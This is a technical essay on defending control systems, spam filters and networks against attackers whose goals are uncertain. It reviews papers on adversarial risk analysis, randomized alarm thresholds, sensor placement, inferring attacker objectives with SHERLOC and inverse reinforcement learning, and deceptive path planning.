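The device against running dry is worse than no device, because it pushes some attackers towards the more damaging flood. A defender who kept the original probabilities of 70% and 30% would calculate an expected loss of 7.9 for that device and conclude that it was an improvement. The simulation avoids this mistake by making a new forecast for each defence.

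The method gets harder when the attacker cannot see the defence, because the attacker then has to guess what the defender will do, and the defender has to model that guess. The guess may in turn depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. Rios Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information and use an uninformative distribution there. This rule is practical, but it does not settle how much the answer depends on where the analyst stops.

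### A test on spam

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, tested the method on 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam. The filter's only input is whether each of 54 words appears in a message. The spammer may add one word that makes the message look more innocent. For each message it receives, the filter considers which original messages the spammer could have changed into it, as the filter in the 2004 spam game does, but it weights them by the simulated forecast.

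The researchers trained on three quarters of the mail, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. Rios Insua and colleagues report these averages, with naive Bayes, a simple and long-established kind of spam filter, for comparison:

| Filter | Test mail | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Untouched | 88.6% | 19.0% |
| Naive Bayes | Attacked | 76.1% | 50.0% |
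| Adversarial risk analysis | Attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% |

The new filter did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on untouched mail. Naveiro and colleagues think this is mainly because a spammer would rarely leave a message unchanged when adding a word takes so little effort. A message that looks like unaltered spam is therefore more likely to be legitimate than naive Bayes estimates, and the new filter blocks fewer such messages by mistake.

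The filter's designers made its task easier by centring their distributions on the spammer's true values and making some of the distributions very narrow. For example, the true gain from a successful message was 5, and the filter assumed an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. So the researchers ran a second test in which the spammer's estimate of its chance of being caught differed from the one the filter assumed. Accuracy stayed above 89%, or above 87% when they made the errors in a different way. A filter based on a single exact estimate was about as accurate when the spammer behaved as expected, but less accurate when it didn't. A filter that allowed for much more uncertainty than there really was also lost accuracy.

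All this concerns a spammer's beliefs, and every spammer in the tests had the same goal of getting spam delivered. The results therefore show little about what happens when a defender centers its distributions on the wrong goal. The calculation is also computationally demanding. With no limit on the changes to a message of $n$ possible words, the spammer has $2^n$ manipulations to choose from, so the researchers had to restrict the attacks or sample from them.

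### Random alarm settings for four tanks

In control systems, the most detailed example of a prior over goals involves setting the threshold of an anomaly detector. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more room for stealthy attacks. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) let the defender switch between thresholds at random. The attacker knows the plant, the detector and the prior, and controls the sensor readings, but cannot see which threshold is in use. It gains nothing if it sets off the alarm.

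The test of this idea used a simulated process with four connected tanks, two sensor signals and a reading every half second. An attack lasts 1,000 readings, or a little over eight minutes. The defender has six settings. The first averages one false alarm every 10 readings (five seconds), and each later setting makes false alarms ten times rarer, up to one every 1,000,000 readings (about six days).

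Of the five attacker types, one is harmless. Each of the other four wants to push the level in a particular tank away from its normal value, and its payoff is the square of the average displacement at the end of the attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus $c_F/\tau$ for false alarms, where $c_F$ is 43,200 and $\tau$ is the number of readings between false alarms.

To see how the defender should randomise, number the settings from 1, the most sensitive, to 6. Let $I_j$ be the most an attacker can gain while staying just under the threshold of setting $j$. An attack of this size escapes if the defender has drawn setting $j$ or a less sensitive one. Call the probability of that $S_j$, so the attacker expects to gain $S_j I_j$. If $i$ is the most sensitive setting that the defender ever uses, the attacker can always get $I_i$ by playing safe. The defender wants no bigger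 attack to be worth the risk, and it achieves this with the fewest false alarms by setting $S_j I_j = I_i$, or $S_j = I_i/I_j$. The probability of setting $j$ itself is $S_j - S_{j+1}$, which gives

$$p_j = \frac{I_i}{I_j} - \frac{I_i}{I_{j+1}} \;\text{ for } i \le j < 6, \qquad p_6 = \frac{I_i}{I_6}$$

Umsonst and colleagues prove this formula for a defender who faces one known attacker.

The gains $I_j$ follow from the detector. It adds the squares of the two normalised residuals and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold $J$. With two sensors and no attack, this happens at any one reading with probability $e^{-J/2}$. The average number of readings between false alarms is therefore $\tau = e^{J/2}$, and so $J = 2 \ln \tau$. Each setting has a $\tau$ ten times that of the one before, which means that the six thresholds are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 5 : 6. In this plant, the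 most that any of the four harmful attackers can gain is proportional to the threshold, so the gains have the same ratio. The formula then needs only fractions:

| Readings between false alarms | Probability if $i = 3$ | Probability if $i = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | $1 - 2/3 = 0.333$ |
| 1,000 | $1 - 3/4 = 0.25$ | $2/3 - 2/4 = 0.167$ |
| 10,000 | $3/4 - 3/5 = 0.15$ | $2/4 - 2/5 = 0.1$ |
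| 100,000 | $3/5 - 3/6 = 0.1$ | $2/5 - 2/6 = 0.067$ |
| 1,000,000 | $3/6 = 0.5$ | $2/6 = 0.333$ |

Umsonst and colleagues found exactly these two lotteries when they solved the full game with all five types. They got (0, 0, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1, 0.5) when the four harmful attackers were equally likely, whether the chance of no attack was 60% or zero. They got (0, 0.333, 0.167, 0.1, 0.067, 0.333) when an attack was certain and the attackers of tanks 1 and 2, who can do more damage, each had a probability of 49%.

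The first lottery limits the attacker's average gain to what it could get if the defender always used the 1,000 setting, but causes a false alarm only about once in 3,750 readings instead of once in 1,000. In return, the defender accepts less certainty, because an attacker who tries the largest attack will escape half the time and then gain twice as much as it could have under the fixed setting.

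### Why the target made no difference

The formula for one known attacker also solves the game with four unknown ones because it uses only ratios of gains. Each attacker's gain is $I_j = \alpha_g J_j$, where $J_j$ is the threshold at setting $j$ and $\alpha_g$ is a constant for the tank that attacker wants to disturb. The constant $\alpha_g$ cancels in the ratios, so a lottery that makes bigger attacks pointless for the attacker of tank 1 does the same for the attacker of tank 4.

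The prior affects only how low the thresholds go. The defender's expected loss depends on the average $\bar\alpha = \sum_g \pi_g \alpha_g$, and when this is high enough, a more sensitive setting is worth adding despite the false alarms. With the paper's costs, the first lottery is best for any $\bar\alpha$ between about 2.3 and 30. A 60% chance of no attack reduced $\bar\alpha$ by 60% but kept it within this range, so the best lottery stayed the same.

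The convenient result would fail if attackers' gains grew with the threshold in different ways. Suppose one attacker gains nothing unless a tank overflows, which is a natural goal for someone attacking a tank, and only attacks big enough to need the 10,000 setting or above can cause an overflow. Against the first lottery, this attacker succeeds with probability 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.5, or 75%. A defender who faced only this attacker could stop it completely by never using the top three settings, but those settings are part of the best lottery against an attacker with a smooth payoff. A defender who might face either attacker would have to decide how likely each one was before choosing the shape of the lottery.

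Other goals fall outside the model. An attacker who wants false alarms is willing to cross the threshold, and so is one who wants fast damage and doesn't care about being seen. The attackers in Kyiv and Poland apparently didn't care once they had begun. Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff of zero after detection is a strong assumption that mostly favours the defender. They defend it on much the same grounds as the other control engineers who study only stealthy attacks.

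### Placing sensors when the target is uncertain

A defender may also have to decide where to put its detectors. *Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Attacks* (Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev, 2023) considers a network in which each node influences its neighbours, as linked tanks do. The attacker injects false data at one node to disturb another, its target. The defender can put sensors on a few nodes but doesn't know which node is the target.

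For each entry point $a$, the defender gives every other node $\rho$ a probability $\pi_a(\rho)$ of being the target. Let $J_\rho(a,\mathcal{M})$ be the greatest disturbance that the attacker can cause at $\rho$ without setting off an alarm at any monitored node in the set $\mathcal{M}$. The expected worst-case impact is

$$Q(a, \mathcal{M}) = \sum_{\rho \ne a} \pi_a(\rho)\, J_\rho(a, \mathcal{M})$$

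The expected impact averages over the attacker's possible targets, but for each target it assumes the most damaging stealthy attack. The defender chooses $\mathcal{M}$ to keep the sum of this impact and the sensor cost low, knowing that the attacker will see the sensors before choosing where to enter.

For many choices of $\mathcal{M}$, the impact is infinite. A rapidly oscillating signal weakens at each step from node to node, and faster oscillation weakens it more. If the target is closer to the entry point than every sensor is, the attacker can speed up the oscillation until hardly any of the signal reaches a sensor, and strengthen the signal to make up for the loss on the way to the target. The model limits neither the frequency nor the strength of the signal. The impact can therefore be finite only if some sensor is at least as close to the entry point as the target is.

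The attacker can enter at any node, and its target may be an adjacent one, so every node must either have a sensor or be next to a node that has one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with suitably tuned local controllers, the expected impact is finite exactly when the monitored nodes meet this condition, that is, when they form a dominating set. In a chain of four tanks, for example, sensors on the two middle tanks are enough. A single sensor on the last tank is not enough, because an attacker could enter at the first tank and disturb the second.

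The proof requires only that the prior give every target a positive probability. The size of that probability doesn't matter, because even one in a million multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite. Two engineers who disagreed about the likely target would therefore still agree on which sets of sensors were acceptable, as long as neither ruled a target out.

The example in the paper is a random network of 50 nodes in which each pair has a 50% chance of being linked. With at most three sensors, there are 20,875 possible placements, and only 20 of them are dominating sets. Nguyen and colleagues treated all targets as equally likely and set every alarm threshold to 1. The best placement had an expected impact of 47.98, and none of the 20 dominating sets exceeded 48.42, which is less than 1% higher. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing any dominating set, so weighing the targets carefully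 could have added almost nothing.

A defender would probably do worse in a real plant than in this example. Each node in the example has about 25 neighbours, while a tank or pipe junction has only a few. If no node had more than four neighbours, a sensor would cover at most five nodes including its own, and covering a network of 50 nodes would take at least ten sensors. The calculation also assumes that the attacker chooses the entry point that does the most harm on average over the possible targets. A real attacker knows its target and would choose the best entry point for reaching its goal, so the true expected impact could be higher than 47.98.

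In a later paper the uncertainty is about the attacker's reach. Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2024), in *Scalable and Optimal Security Allocation in Networks against Stealthy Injection Attacks*, define a type by the number of nodes the attacker can corrupt. Every type has the same goal, to disrupt the network as a whole. The defender minimises

$$\sum_k \phi_k \left[ c(\mathcal{M}) + Q(\mathcal{M} \mid \alpha_k) \right]$$

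where $c(\mathcal{M})$ is the cost of the sensors, $\phi_k$ is the probability of an attacker who corrupts $\alpha_k$ nodes, and $Q(\mathcal{M} \mid \alpha_k)$ is the worst that this attacker can do. The model also limits the energy of the attack signal, which keeps the impact finite wherever the sensors are. The defender no longer needs a dominating set to avoid an infinite loss, so the probabilities have more influence on where the sensors go.

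In tests on 20 random ten-node networks, the method found the same best placements as an exhaustive search. With suitably designed controllers, a faster version cut the time for a 70-node network from 167 minutes to under three. In the ten-node tests, the three types had probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. Types involving more nodes had lower probabilities because the researchers assumed that attacks needing fewer resources are more likely. That assumption may not hold for attackers who can repeat one technique at many sites, as those who struck the Polish wind and solar farms did.

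### Where would the probabilities come from?

All three control papers suggest getting these probabilities from a risk assessment. Umsonst and colleagues compare their method to ARMOR, a system based on game theory that Los Angeles International Airport has used for security, which also draws on risk assessments. A risk assessment can establish which tanks could overflow and how bad that would be, but there is far less evidence for estimating how often someone will try to cause an overflow.

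The main objection to planning with a prior over goals is that there is little evidence to base it on. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of thousands of pumps, but the known attacks on industrial plants are too few and too disputed to support a similar estimate. Unlike equipment failures, attacks can also change in response to the defence. A saboteur might look for the pump with the weakest protection, in which case the frequencies of past targets would be a poor guide once the defences had changed. Adversarial risk analysis partly addresses this by forecasting the attacker's response to each defence, but it still needs probability distributions for what attackers want, and the evidence for those is just as thin.

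One reply is that the defender may not need accurate probabilities. It can vary them and see whether the decision changes, a procedure called sensitivity analysis. The four-tank example is useful here because it separates two things that the defender doesn't know. Which tank the attacker wants to disturb has no effect on the shape of the lottery. The chance of an attack in a given period does matter, and the paper's figures for a single attacker, its most damaging one, are enough to calculate how much. Each entry below is the defender's expected cost per period, including false alarms, if the attacker responds as well as it can:

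| Most sensitive setting in the lottery | Attack in 0.1% of periods | Attack in 1% of periods | Attack in 10% of periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 19.5 | **91.6** |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | **11.6** | 107.7 |
| 100,000 | **1.4** | 13.4 | 133.5 |
| Always 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 160.1 |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. The best row stays the same over wide ranges of probability, and the 1,000 row is best from about 4% to 53%. A defender who estimated 10% would lose nothing if the true probability were 30%, but would pay nearly nine times too much, almost all of it for false alarms, if it were 0.1%. So the defender needs to know the probability's rough order of magnitude. Even that is hard to establish for attacks on a particular plant, and the true probability may well be far below any in the table.

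The defender can also admit this and work with a set of priors instead of a single one. If $\Pi$ is the set of priors it considers reasonable, and $a_g(d)$ is the response of type $g$ to defence $d$, a cautious choice is

$$\min_d \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_g \pi_g\, L(d, a_g(d))$$

A defender who thinks attacks occur in 0.1% to 1% of periods would choose the 10,000 row, whose expected cost is at most 11.6. If it can only narrow the range to 0.1% to 10%, it would choose the 1,000 row, and its expected cost would be 12.3 instead of 1.4 if the true rate were 0.1%. The less the defender claims to know, the closer this rule comes to preparing for the worst attacker on the list. That seems a fair way to treat ignorance, but the defender must then justify the limits of the range, and the evidence for those is no better.

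Sometimes a defence is good under almost any prior, so the quality of the probabilities hardly matters. The dominating sets are the clearest example. A defender would benefit from looking for such a defence before arguing over whether a target has a 5% or a 20% chance of attack.

None of these replies covers a goal that the defender left off the list. Every prior in the four-tank example gives a probability of zero to an attacker who wants false alarms, and so does every set of such priors. Robust Bayesian statistics, a field that Rios Insua and colleagues suggest drawing on, has a simple device for this. The defender sets aside a probability $\varepsilon$ for attackers it hasn't thought of and assumes the worst about them. With $W(d)$ again standing for the greatest loss over the capability set, the defender then minimises

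$$(1-\varepsilon) \sum_g \pi_g\, L(d, a_g(d)) + \varepsilon\, W(d)$$

The defender trusts its list completely when $\varepsilon = 0$, and ignores the list and adopts the worst-case defence when $\varepsilon = 1$. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ either, but because it is a single number, an operator can try several values and see where the recommended defence changes.

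## Can the goal be worked out from the attack itself?

A defender with little evidence for a prior can infer the goal from the attack only if attackers with different goals would act differently. Suppose the defender thinks two types of attacker are equally likely, and both would make the same change to the same sensor. After the defender sees that change, the two types are still equally likely. Non-identifiability means that different attackers would produce the same observed attack. The disputes over Kyiv and Poland partly involved this problem. In simple models, non-identifiability can be proved mathematically.

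### Running the attack calculation backwards

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, ask what a defender can learn about an attacker from their attacks. The same researchers built CP-ATK, which computes an attack from a known target, whereas SHERLOC works backward from the attack to the target.

They describe an attacker by its knowledge $K$, its capability $C$ and its objective $O$, much as Biggio and Roli do. Its best attack on an input $x$, written $\delta^*(x; K, C, O)$, is the list of changes within its capability that it expects to serve its objective best. The defender has seen $k$ attacks, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_k$, on the inputs $x_1$ to $x_k$. It looks for the attacker whose best attacks come closest to the ones it saw:

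$$(\hat K, \hat C, \hat O) \in \arg\min_{K, C, O} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\| \delta_i - \delta^*(x_i; K, C, O) \right\|$$

The fitting procedure is a search inside a search:

1. Start with a guess at $K$, $C$ and $O$.
2. Compute the best attack that this attacker would make on each of the $k$ inputs.
3. Measure how far these attacks are from the observed ones.
4. Adjust the guess to reduce the distance, and return to step 2.

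The standard version restarts the search six times. A defender who knows more about the attacker can use that information to restrict the guesses or penalize implausible ones.

Before it can start, the defender needs the untampered inputs and the attacker's parametric form, meaning the formula for its score and its limits with only the numbers missing. The operator of a water tank sees only the false reading, and would need a second instrument or a good model of the process to tell how the attacker changed it.

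Choi and colleagues distinguish reproducing an attack from recovering the attacker. An inferred attacker reproduces the attacks if its best attacks match them. The defender has recovered the real attacker only if the inferred $K$, $C$ and $O$ are close to the true ones.

### Why one attack fits many attackers

The proof concerns linear models, whose output is $Mx$ for a matrix $M$ with one row per output and one column per input. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the output by $M\delta$, whatever $x$ was. The attacker wants to move the output as far as it can within a budget $c$:

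$$\max_{\delta} \; \delta^\top M^\top W M \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^\top C \delta \le c$$

Here $M$ is the model the attacker has in mind. The matrix $W$ represents the attacker's objective by weighting the different movements of the output, and $C$ is now a matrix that sets the penalty for each change to the input.

The input $x$ doesn't appear in this problem, so the attacker makes the same best change every time, and the defender learns no more from a thousand observed attacks than from one. The changes $\delta$ and $-\delta$ also earn the same score. An attacker who under-reports a tank's level to flood it could therefore have the same $W$ as one who over-reports it to run the tank dry, and the defender couldn't tell their goals apart by fitting a score from this family.

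Choi and colleagues state that, for a linear model and any attack $\delta$:

1. whatever the attacker's knowledge and capability, some objective makes $\delta$ its best attack;
2. whatever its knowledge and objective, some capability does;
3. whatever its capability and objective, some knowledge does.

The second statement matters most to a defender trying to identify the goal. An attacker who can reach only the level sensor will attack it regardless of the goal. The defender cannot use the attack to rule out any objective of this form without knowing independently what else the attacker could have done.

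The proof needs some repair. For the first statement, Choi and colleagues write $W = V^\top V$ and $C = G^\top G$. With $z = G\delta$, the attacker's problem is to find the $z$ of a given length that the matrix $VMG^{-1}$ stretches most. They pick a matrix $V_0$ that stretches the observed attack's $z$ most, and set $V = V_0 G M^{-1}$, so that $VMG^{-1} = V_0$. This step works only if $M$ has an inverse, which requires as many outputs as inputs. An ordinary regression or yes-or-no classifier has many inputs and one output. Handwritten digit recognition, one of the paper's tests, has 16 inputs and only ten possible digits.

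With a single output, $W$ is a positive number that scales the attacker's score without changing which attack is best. Every value of $W$ therefore predicts the same attack, and no value can explain any other. Even if the defender observes the predicted attack, they can't recover the objective, because every value of $W$ fits it equally well.

For the second statement, the proof sets $C = M^\top W M$ and $c = \delta^\top C \delta$. The attacker's cost then equals its score, so every attack that uses the whole budget scores exactly $c$. All of these attacks are equally optimal, and the attacker would have no reason to choose the observed attack $\delta$ over the others.

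A stronger construction removes the ties. Let $S = M^\top W M$, and add a matrix $P$ that charges nothing for multiples of $\delta$ and something for every other change, such as $P = I - \delta\delta^\top / \|\delta\|^2$. Then set $C = S + P$ and $c = \delta^\top S \delta$. Any change $z$ within the budget satisfies

$$z^\top S z \;\le\; c - z^\top P z \;\le\; c$$

and its score reaches $c$ only if $z$ is $\delta$ or $-\delta$. The observed attack is now the only best one, apart from its sign. This version also works for models with one output. It needs only $M\delta \ne 0$, meaning that the attack has some effect on the model the attacker has in mind. No attacker of this kind would choose a change that it expected to do nothing.

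The third statement doesn't have these problems. For a single-output model, for instance, an attacker who believes the model's weights are $\delta^\top C$ will choose $\delta$ or $-\delta$. The central claim therefore still holds, although the first part applies to fewer models than the theorem suggests.

### Two attackers and one defence

The ambiguity would be harmless if every attacker that fits an attack reacted to a defence in the same way. In a hypothetical example, an attacker can change the readings of two sensors. Attacker 1 cares more about the first sensor and finds both equally easy to change. Attacker 2 cares about both equally but finds the second harder to change. Each does best by spending its whole budget on the first sensor.

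| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises | $4a^2 + b^2$ | $a^2 + b^2$ |
| Limit | $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$ | $a^2 + 2b^2 \le 1$ |
| Score from changing only $a$, or only $b$ | **4**, or 1 | **1**, or 0.5 |
| Limit after the defender triples the cost of $a$ | $3a^2 + b^2 \le 1$ | $3a^2 + 2b^2 \le 1$ |
| Score from changing only $a$, or only $b$ | **1.33**, or 1 | 0.33, or **0.5** |

At first, both attackers change $a$ by 1 and leave $b$ alone, so the defender cannot tell them apart. The defender then makes the first sensor three times as hard to change, perhaps by adding authentication to its messages. Attacker 1 still changes the first sensor, but only by about 0.58, while Attacker 2 switches to the second sensor and changes it by about 0.71.

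A defender who had fitted attacker 1 to the evidence would have reproduced the original attack perfectly. The defender would also have expected the second sensor to stay safe, and would have been wrong if the real attacker was attacker 2.

### How well does SHERLOC recover an attacker?

Choi and colleagues tested the method on generated data and on three standard datasets: an energy dataset, measurements from breast-cancer cases, and handwritten digits. None of them comes from a control system. A recovery score of 1 means the inferred value matches the truth, 0 means it is no better than the starting assumption, and a negative score means it is worse. The test models were linear or polynomial, mostly quadratic.

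On the generated data, the inferred attackers reproduced the attacks almost perfectly in every setting, with scores of at least 0.95 out of 1. Recovery was much more uneven:

| Number of inputs | Objective, linear | Objective, quadratic | Capability, linear | Knowledge, linear | Knowledge, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.02–0.34 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.20 | not tested |
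| 8 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.17 | 0.02 | not tested |
| 12 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.46–0.50 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.64–0.72 |

For linear models, scores for recovering the attacker's objective drop from 1.00 with two inputs to between 0.15 and 0.30 with four to sixteen. Choi and colleagues suggest that more possible attackers fit the evidence as the number of inputs grows. The capability scores are consistent with this explanation, but the objective scores rise slightly after four inputs.

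Counting the unknowns helps explain the capability column. Those tests used an enhanced version, SHERLOC+, which starts with the eigenvalues of the cost matrix $C$, so the defender knows how much the attacker's costs vary between directions but not which directions have low costs. With $d$ inputs, the missing orientation has $d(d-1)/2$ unknown angles, while an attack supplies at most $d$ numbers. Two inputs leave one angle to find from two numbers, but 16 inputs leave 120 angles to find from 16 numbers, and further attacks on a linear model only repeat the same 16.

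The attacker's goal is easier to infer with quadratic models because the effect of a change depends on the input. The best attack therefore differs between inputs, and each observed attack further narrows the set of possible attackers. Scores for recovering the objective were close to 1.0 on generated data and 0.87 to 0.95 on the handwritten digits. The attacker's knowledge remained hard to recover, with scores rising only from 0.46–0.48 to 0.49–0.50 when the number of observed attacks increased from 100 to 5,000.

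Some of these scores overstate how well the method works. For generated data, Choi and colleagues took the versions that reproduced the attacks and reported the one that recovered the attacker best. A real defender couldn't choose this way without already knowing the true attacker. On real data with linear models, some recovery scores were strongly negative even when the method reproduced the attacks perfectly, such as −11.7 for capability on the breast-cancer data.

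### Defending against the wrong attacker

The defender may not need the true attacker if an imitation is good enough to train against. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist three attackers: the one the defender assumed at the start, the one SHERLOC inferred, and the real one. Their measure of success is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{D(\text{inferred}) - D(\text{assumed})}{D(\text{real}) - D(\text{assumed})}$$

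where $D$ is the effectiveness of the resulting defence. A gain of 100% means that the inferred attacker was as useful as the real one.

When the defender inferred the attacker's knowledge, the gain was 89% to 100%. On the digits with a linear model, it was 95% to 97%, even though the inferred knowledge was barely more accurate than the starting assumption. When the defender inferred the objective, the gain was 72% to 105%. Observing attacks did help, since a defender with the same advance information but no observed attacks achieved only 15% to 20%.

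The possible gains were small, however. The formula's denominator, which researchers call headroom, is the most that the defender could hope to gain from knowing the attacker. In the tests of the objective, headroom was only 0.02 to 0.03 in the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so the difference between a gain of 72% and one of 105% is less than one percentage point. The largest headroom, 0.14 on a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, came from a test of knowledge. For capability, headroom was generally below 0.02, so Choi and colleagues draw no conclusion about defences based on inferred capability.

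The gains are plausible because a defence trained against an attack depends on what the attack does, and the inferred attackers copy the real attacks well. The two-sensor example involves a different kind of defence, one that changes the attacker's costs. A high gain in these tests doesn't show that an inferred attacker would predict what the real one does next.

### Changing the conditions to learn more

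The defender in the two-sensor example can also tell the attackers apart by tripling the cost of attacking the first sensor and watching the response. Attacker 2 abandons that sensor once the cost has more than doubled, while attacker 1 does so only once it has more than quadrupled.

This agrees with results from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from its actions. The agent faces a Markov decision process, as the attacker does in CP-ATK, but the observer doesn't know the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes such methods as inverse optimisation, which also describes SHERLOC, and they have the same weakness as SHERLOC. In the simplest example, from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent receives the same reward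 whatever it does, so that reward fits any behaviour.

Watching the agent under different conditions can remove much of the ambiguity about its goal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that one environment could be enough if it changes over time and the agent adapts while its reward stays fixed. The proofs apply to agents that randomise in a particular way, choosing better actions more often, and real saboteurs may not behave like that.

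How much ambiguity a defender can accept depends on how it will use the answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about learned rewards in general. Either attacker in the example is good enough for predicting the next attack on an unchanged plant, but a defender that is about to change the costs can't safely rely on either.

A defender can also act in ways that reveal more about the attacker's goal. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game in which a leader moves along a path and a follower tries to track that path multiplied by a hidden number, which represents the follower's intent. The leader plans a path that serves its own purpose and also makes the number easier to estimate. If the leader stayed at zero, it would learn nothing, because any multiple of zero is zero.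 The follower randomises its actions to hide the number, but in this continuous-time model the randomness averages out and leaves the follower's path unchanged.

The leader has large advantages in this game. It knows the follower's cost function and most of its parameters, and the follower doesn't know that anyone is trying to infer its intent. An operator probing a real intruder would rarely know so much, and would have to leave the intruder active in the meantime. A decoy system would be a safer place to try this. If a saboteur strikes once and leaves, the defender gets no second observation.

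### Preferences in intrusion logs

Inverse reinforcement learning can be applied to break-ins because computer logs record the sequence of an intruder's actions. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) used logs of six attacks from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A red team, experts who imitate real intruders, carried out four of the attacks on a FreeBSD computer and two on a Linux one.

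The method first links processes, files and network connections in the logs into a graph of what affected what. It then looks for patterns in the graph that match known steps in an attack, such as downloading a tool. This turned logs with up to 469,094 recorded interactions into sequences of 7 to 55 attacker actions. Finally, it finds the weights $w_i$ in a reward $R = \sum_i w_i \phi_i$ that best explain the sequence. The six features $\phi_i$ are fixed in advance:

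| Feature | Action that counts towards it |
|---|---|
| Discoverability | Downloading tools to the computer |
| Attributability | Contacting the attacker's command server |
| Sophistication | Gaining full control at the first entry |
| Impact | Raising the attacker's privileges |
| Duration | Stealing data |
| Evasion | Deleting evidence |

Shinde and Doshi compared how two inverse reinforcement learning methods ranked the six features. The rank correlation was 0.94 for four attacks, 0.82 for another and 0.77, which was not statistically significant, for the last. They found the rankings consistent with the attackers' true preferences.

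But the list of true preferences used to check the method comes from the same actions the method analyzes. If the intruder raised its privileges, the list includes "impact", and the method gives weight to impact for the same reason. Agreement between the two shows that the software read the logs correctly, but it is weak evidence about what the red team wanted, because two methods given the same sequence of actions could make the same mistake.

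The method can also mistake inability for lack of interest. In one attack, the intruder neither raised its privileges nor deleted its files. Shinde and Doshi describe this as a failure, yet they count the negative weights for impact and evasion as correct inferences about preferences. A less capable attacker who strongly wanted both impact and evasion could have left the same log. The SHERLOC theorem describes the same confusion between capability and objective.

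Shinde and Doshi argue that a group's preferences change less than its tools and could help investigators recognise it. That may be true, but testing it would require several attacks by each of several known groups. For an industrial operator, the bigger limitation is that the features describe how an intruder behaves on a computer. None of them shows whether the intruder wants to flood a tank or run it dry. *Impact* here means greater control of the computer, which an intruder with either goal would want.

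### Predicting the target from a map

A defender can instead ask which assets an intruder could still reach. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (Eze, Ali and colleagues, 2026) considers an intruder who was seen once and then lost. It represents the site as a graph of places, with a travel time for each connection. The intruder can be at a place only if there has been time to get there since the sighting. That place matters for a given target only if the intruder could still reach the target from it in the time left.

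The method ranks possible targets by a weighted sum:

$$R(v) = 0.2\,C_D(v) + 0.3\,C_C(v) + 0.5\,S(v)$$

The first term measures how many connections place $v$ has, and the second measures how quickly an intruder can get there from elsewhere. $S(v)$ is the value the defender gives to the asset, from 0 to 1. The assumed goals are therefore the places the defender considers valuable.

The data for target prediction were two invented sites, one of them an office building with 11 locations and a single most valuable room, which the method ranked first. The other was an industrial complex with 42 locations and several valuable assets, where Eze and colleagues tried five scenarios:

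| Ranking | True target ranked first | True target in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Defender's values only | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Number of connections only | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Random order (expected) | 10% | 30% |

In the tests, the full formula did no better than the defender's values alone. Eze and colleagues also chose the targets, and gave high values to the kinds of asset they expected an attacker to want. They call the tests an illustrative proof of concept and recommend using the ranking as a shortlist.

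The shortlist depends heavily on the assigned values. When the researchers randomly changed every value by up to 10%, the top target in one scenario at the complex stayed the same in 58% of trials. With changes of up to 30%, it stayed the same in only 24%. Assigning the values is difficult in much the same way as choosing a prior, because they stand in for probabilities the defender lacks.

Their third test used a real network of 50 household and office devices, but here the researchers supplied the target. About 90% of the devices connect through one gateway, and the formula ranked the gateway first wherever the intruder started.

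The part of the method that uses travel times is more dependable than the ranking. Once a target is given, it can discard places that the intruder cannot pass through in time. At the industrial complex, this reduced the map from 42 locations to 9 in one scenario without losing any feasible route to the data centre. The travel times are also estimates, but a guard can check them by timing the walk, which is not possible for estimates of how much an intruder wants to reach a target.

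### Attackers who disguise their aim

All these methods assume that the attacker acts on its real goal, but an attacker who expects the defender to infer its goal may act differently. Research on deceptive path planning studies agents that hide their destination, for example by exaggerating a move towards a false one. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) assumes that the observer is passive and expects an efficient route. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) notes that earlier methods generally assumed a passive observer too, and considers one who can interfere. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies observers who learn from repeated encounters.

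Hiding a goal usually means accepting a worse result. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a radar hides its strategy by deliberately choosing responses that are worse for it. In the two-sensor example, attacker 1 could pass for attacker 2 after the cost of the first sensor triples, but only by changing the second sensor by 0.71, which would give it a score of 0.5 instead of 1.33. Attacker 1 might still benefit if the defender then relaxed the protection on the first sensor, because it could again score 4 there.

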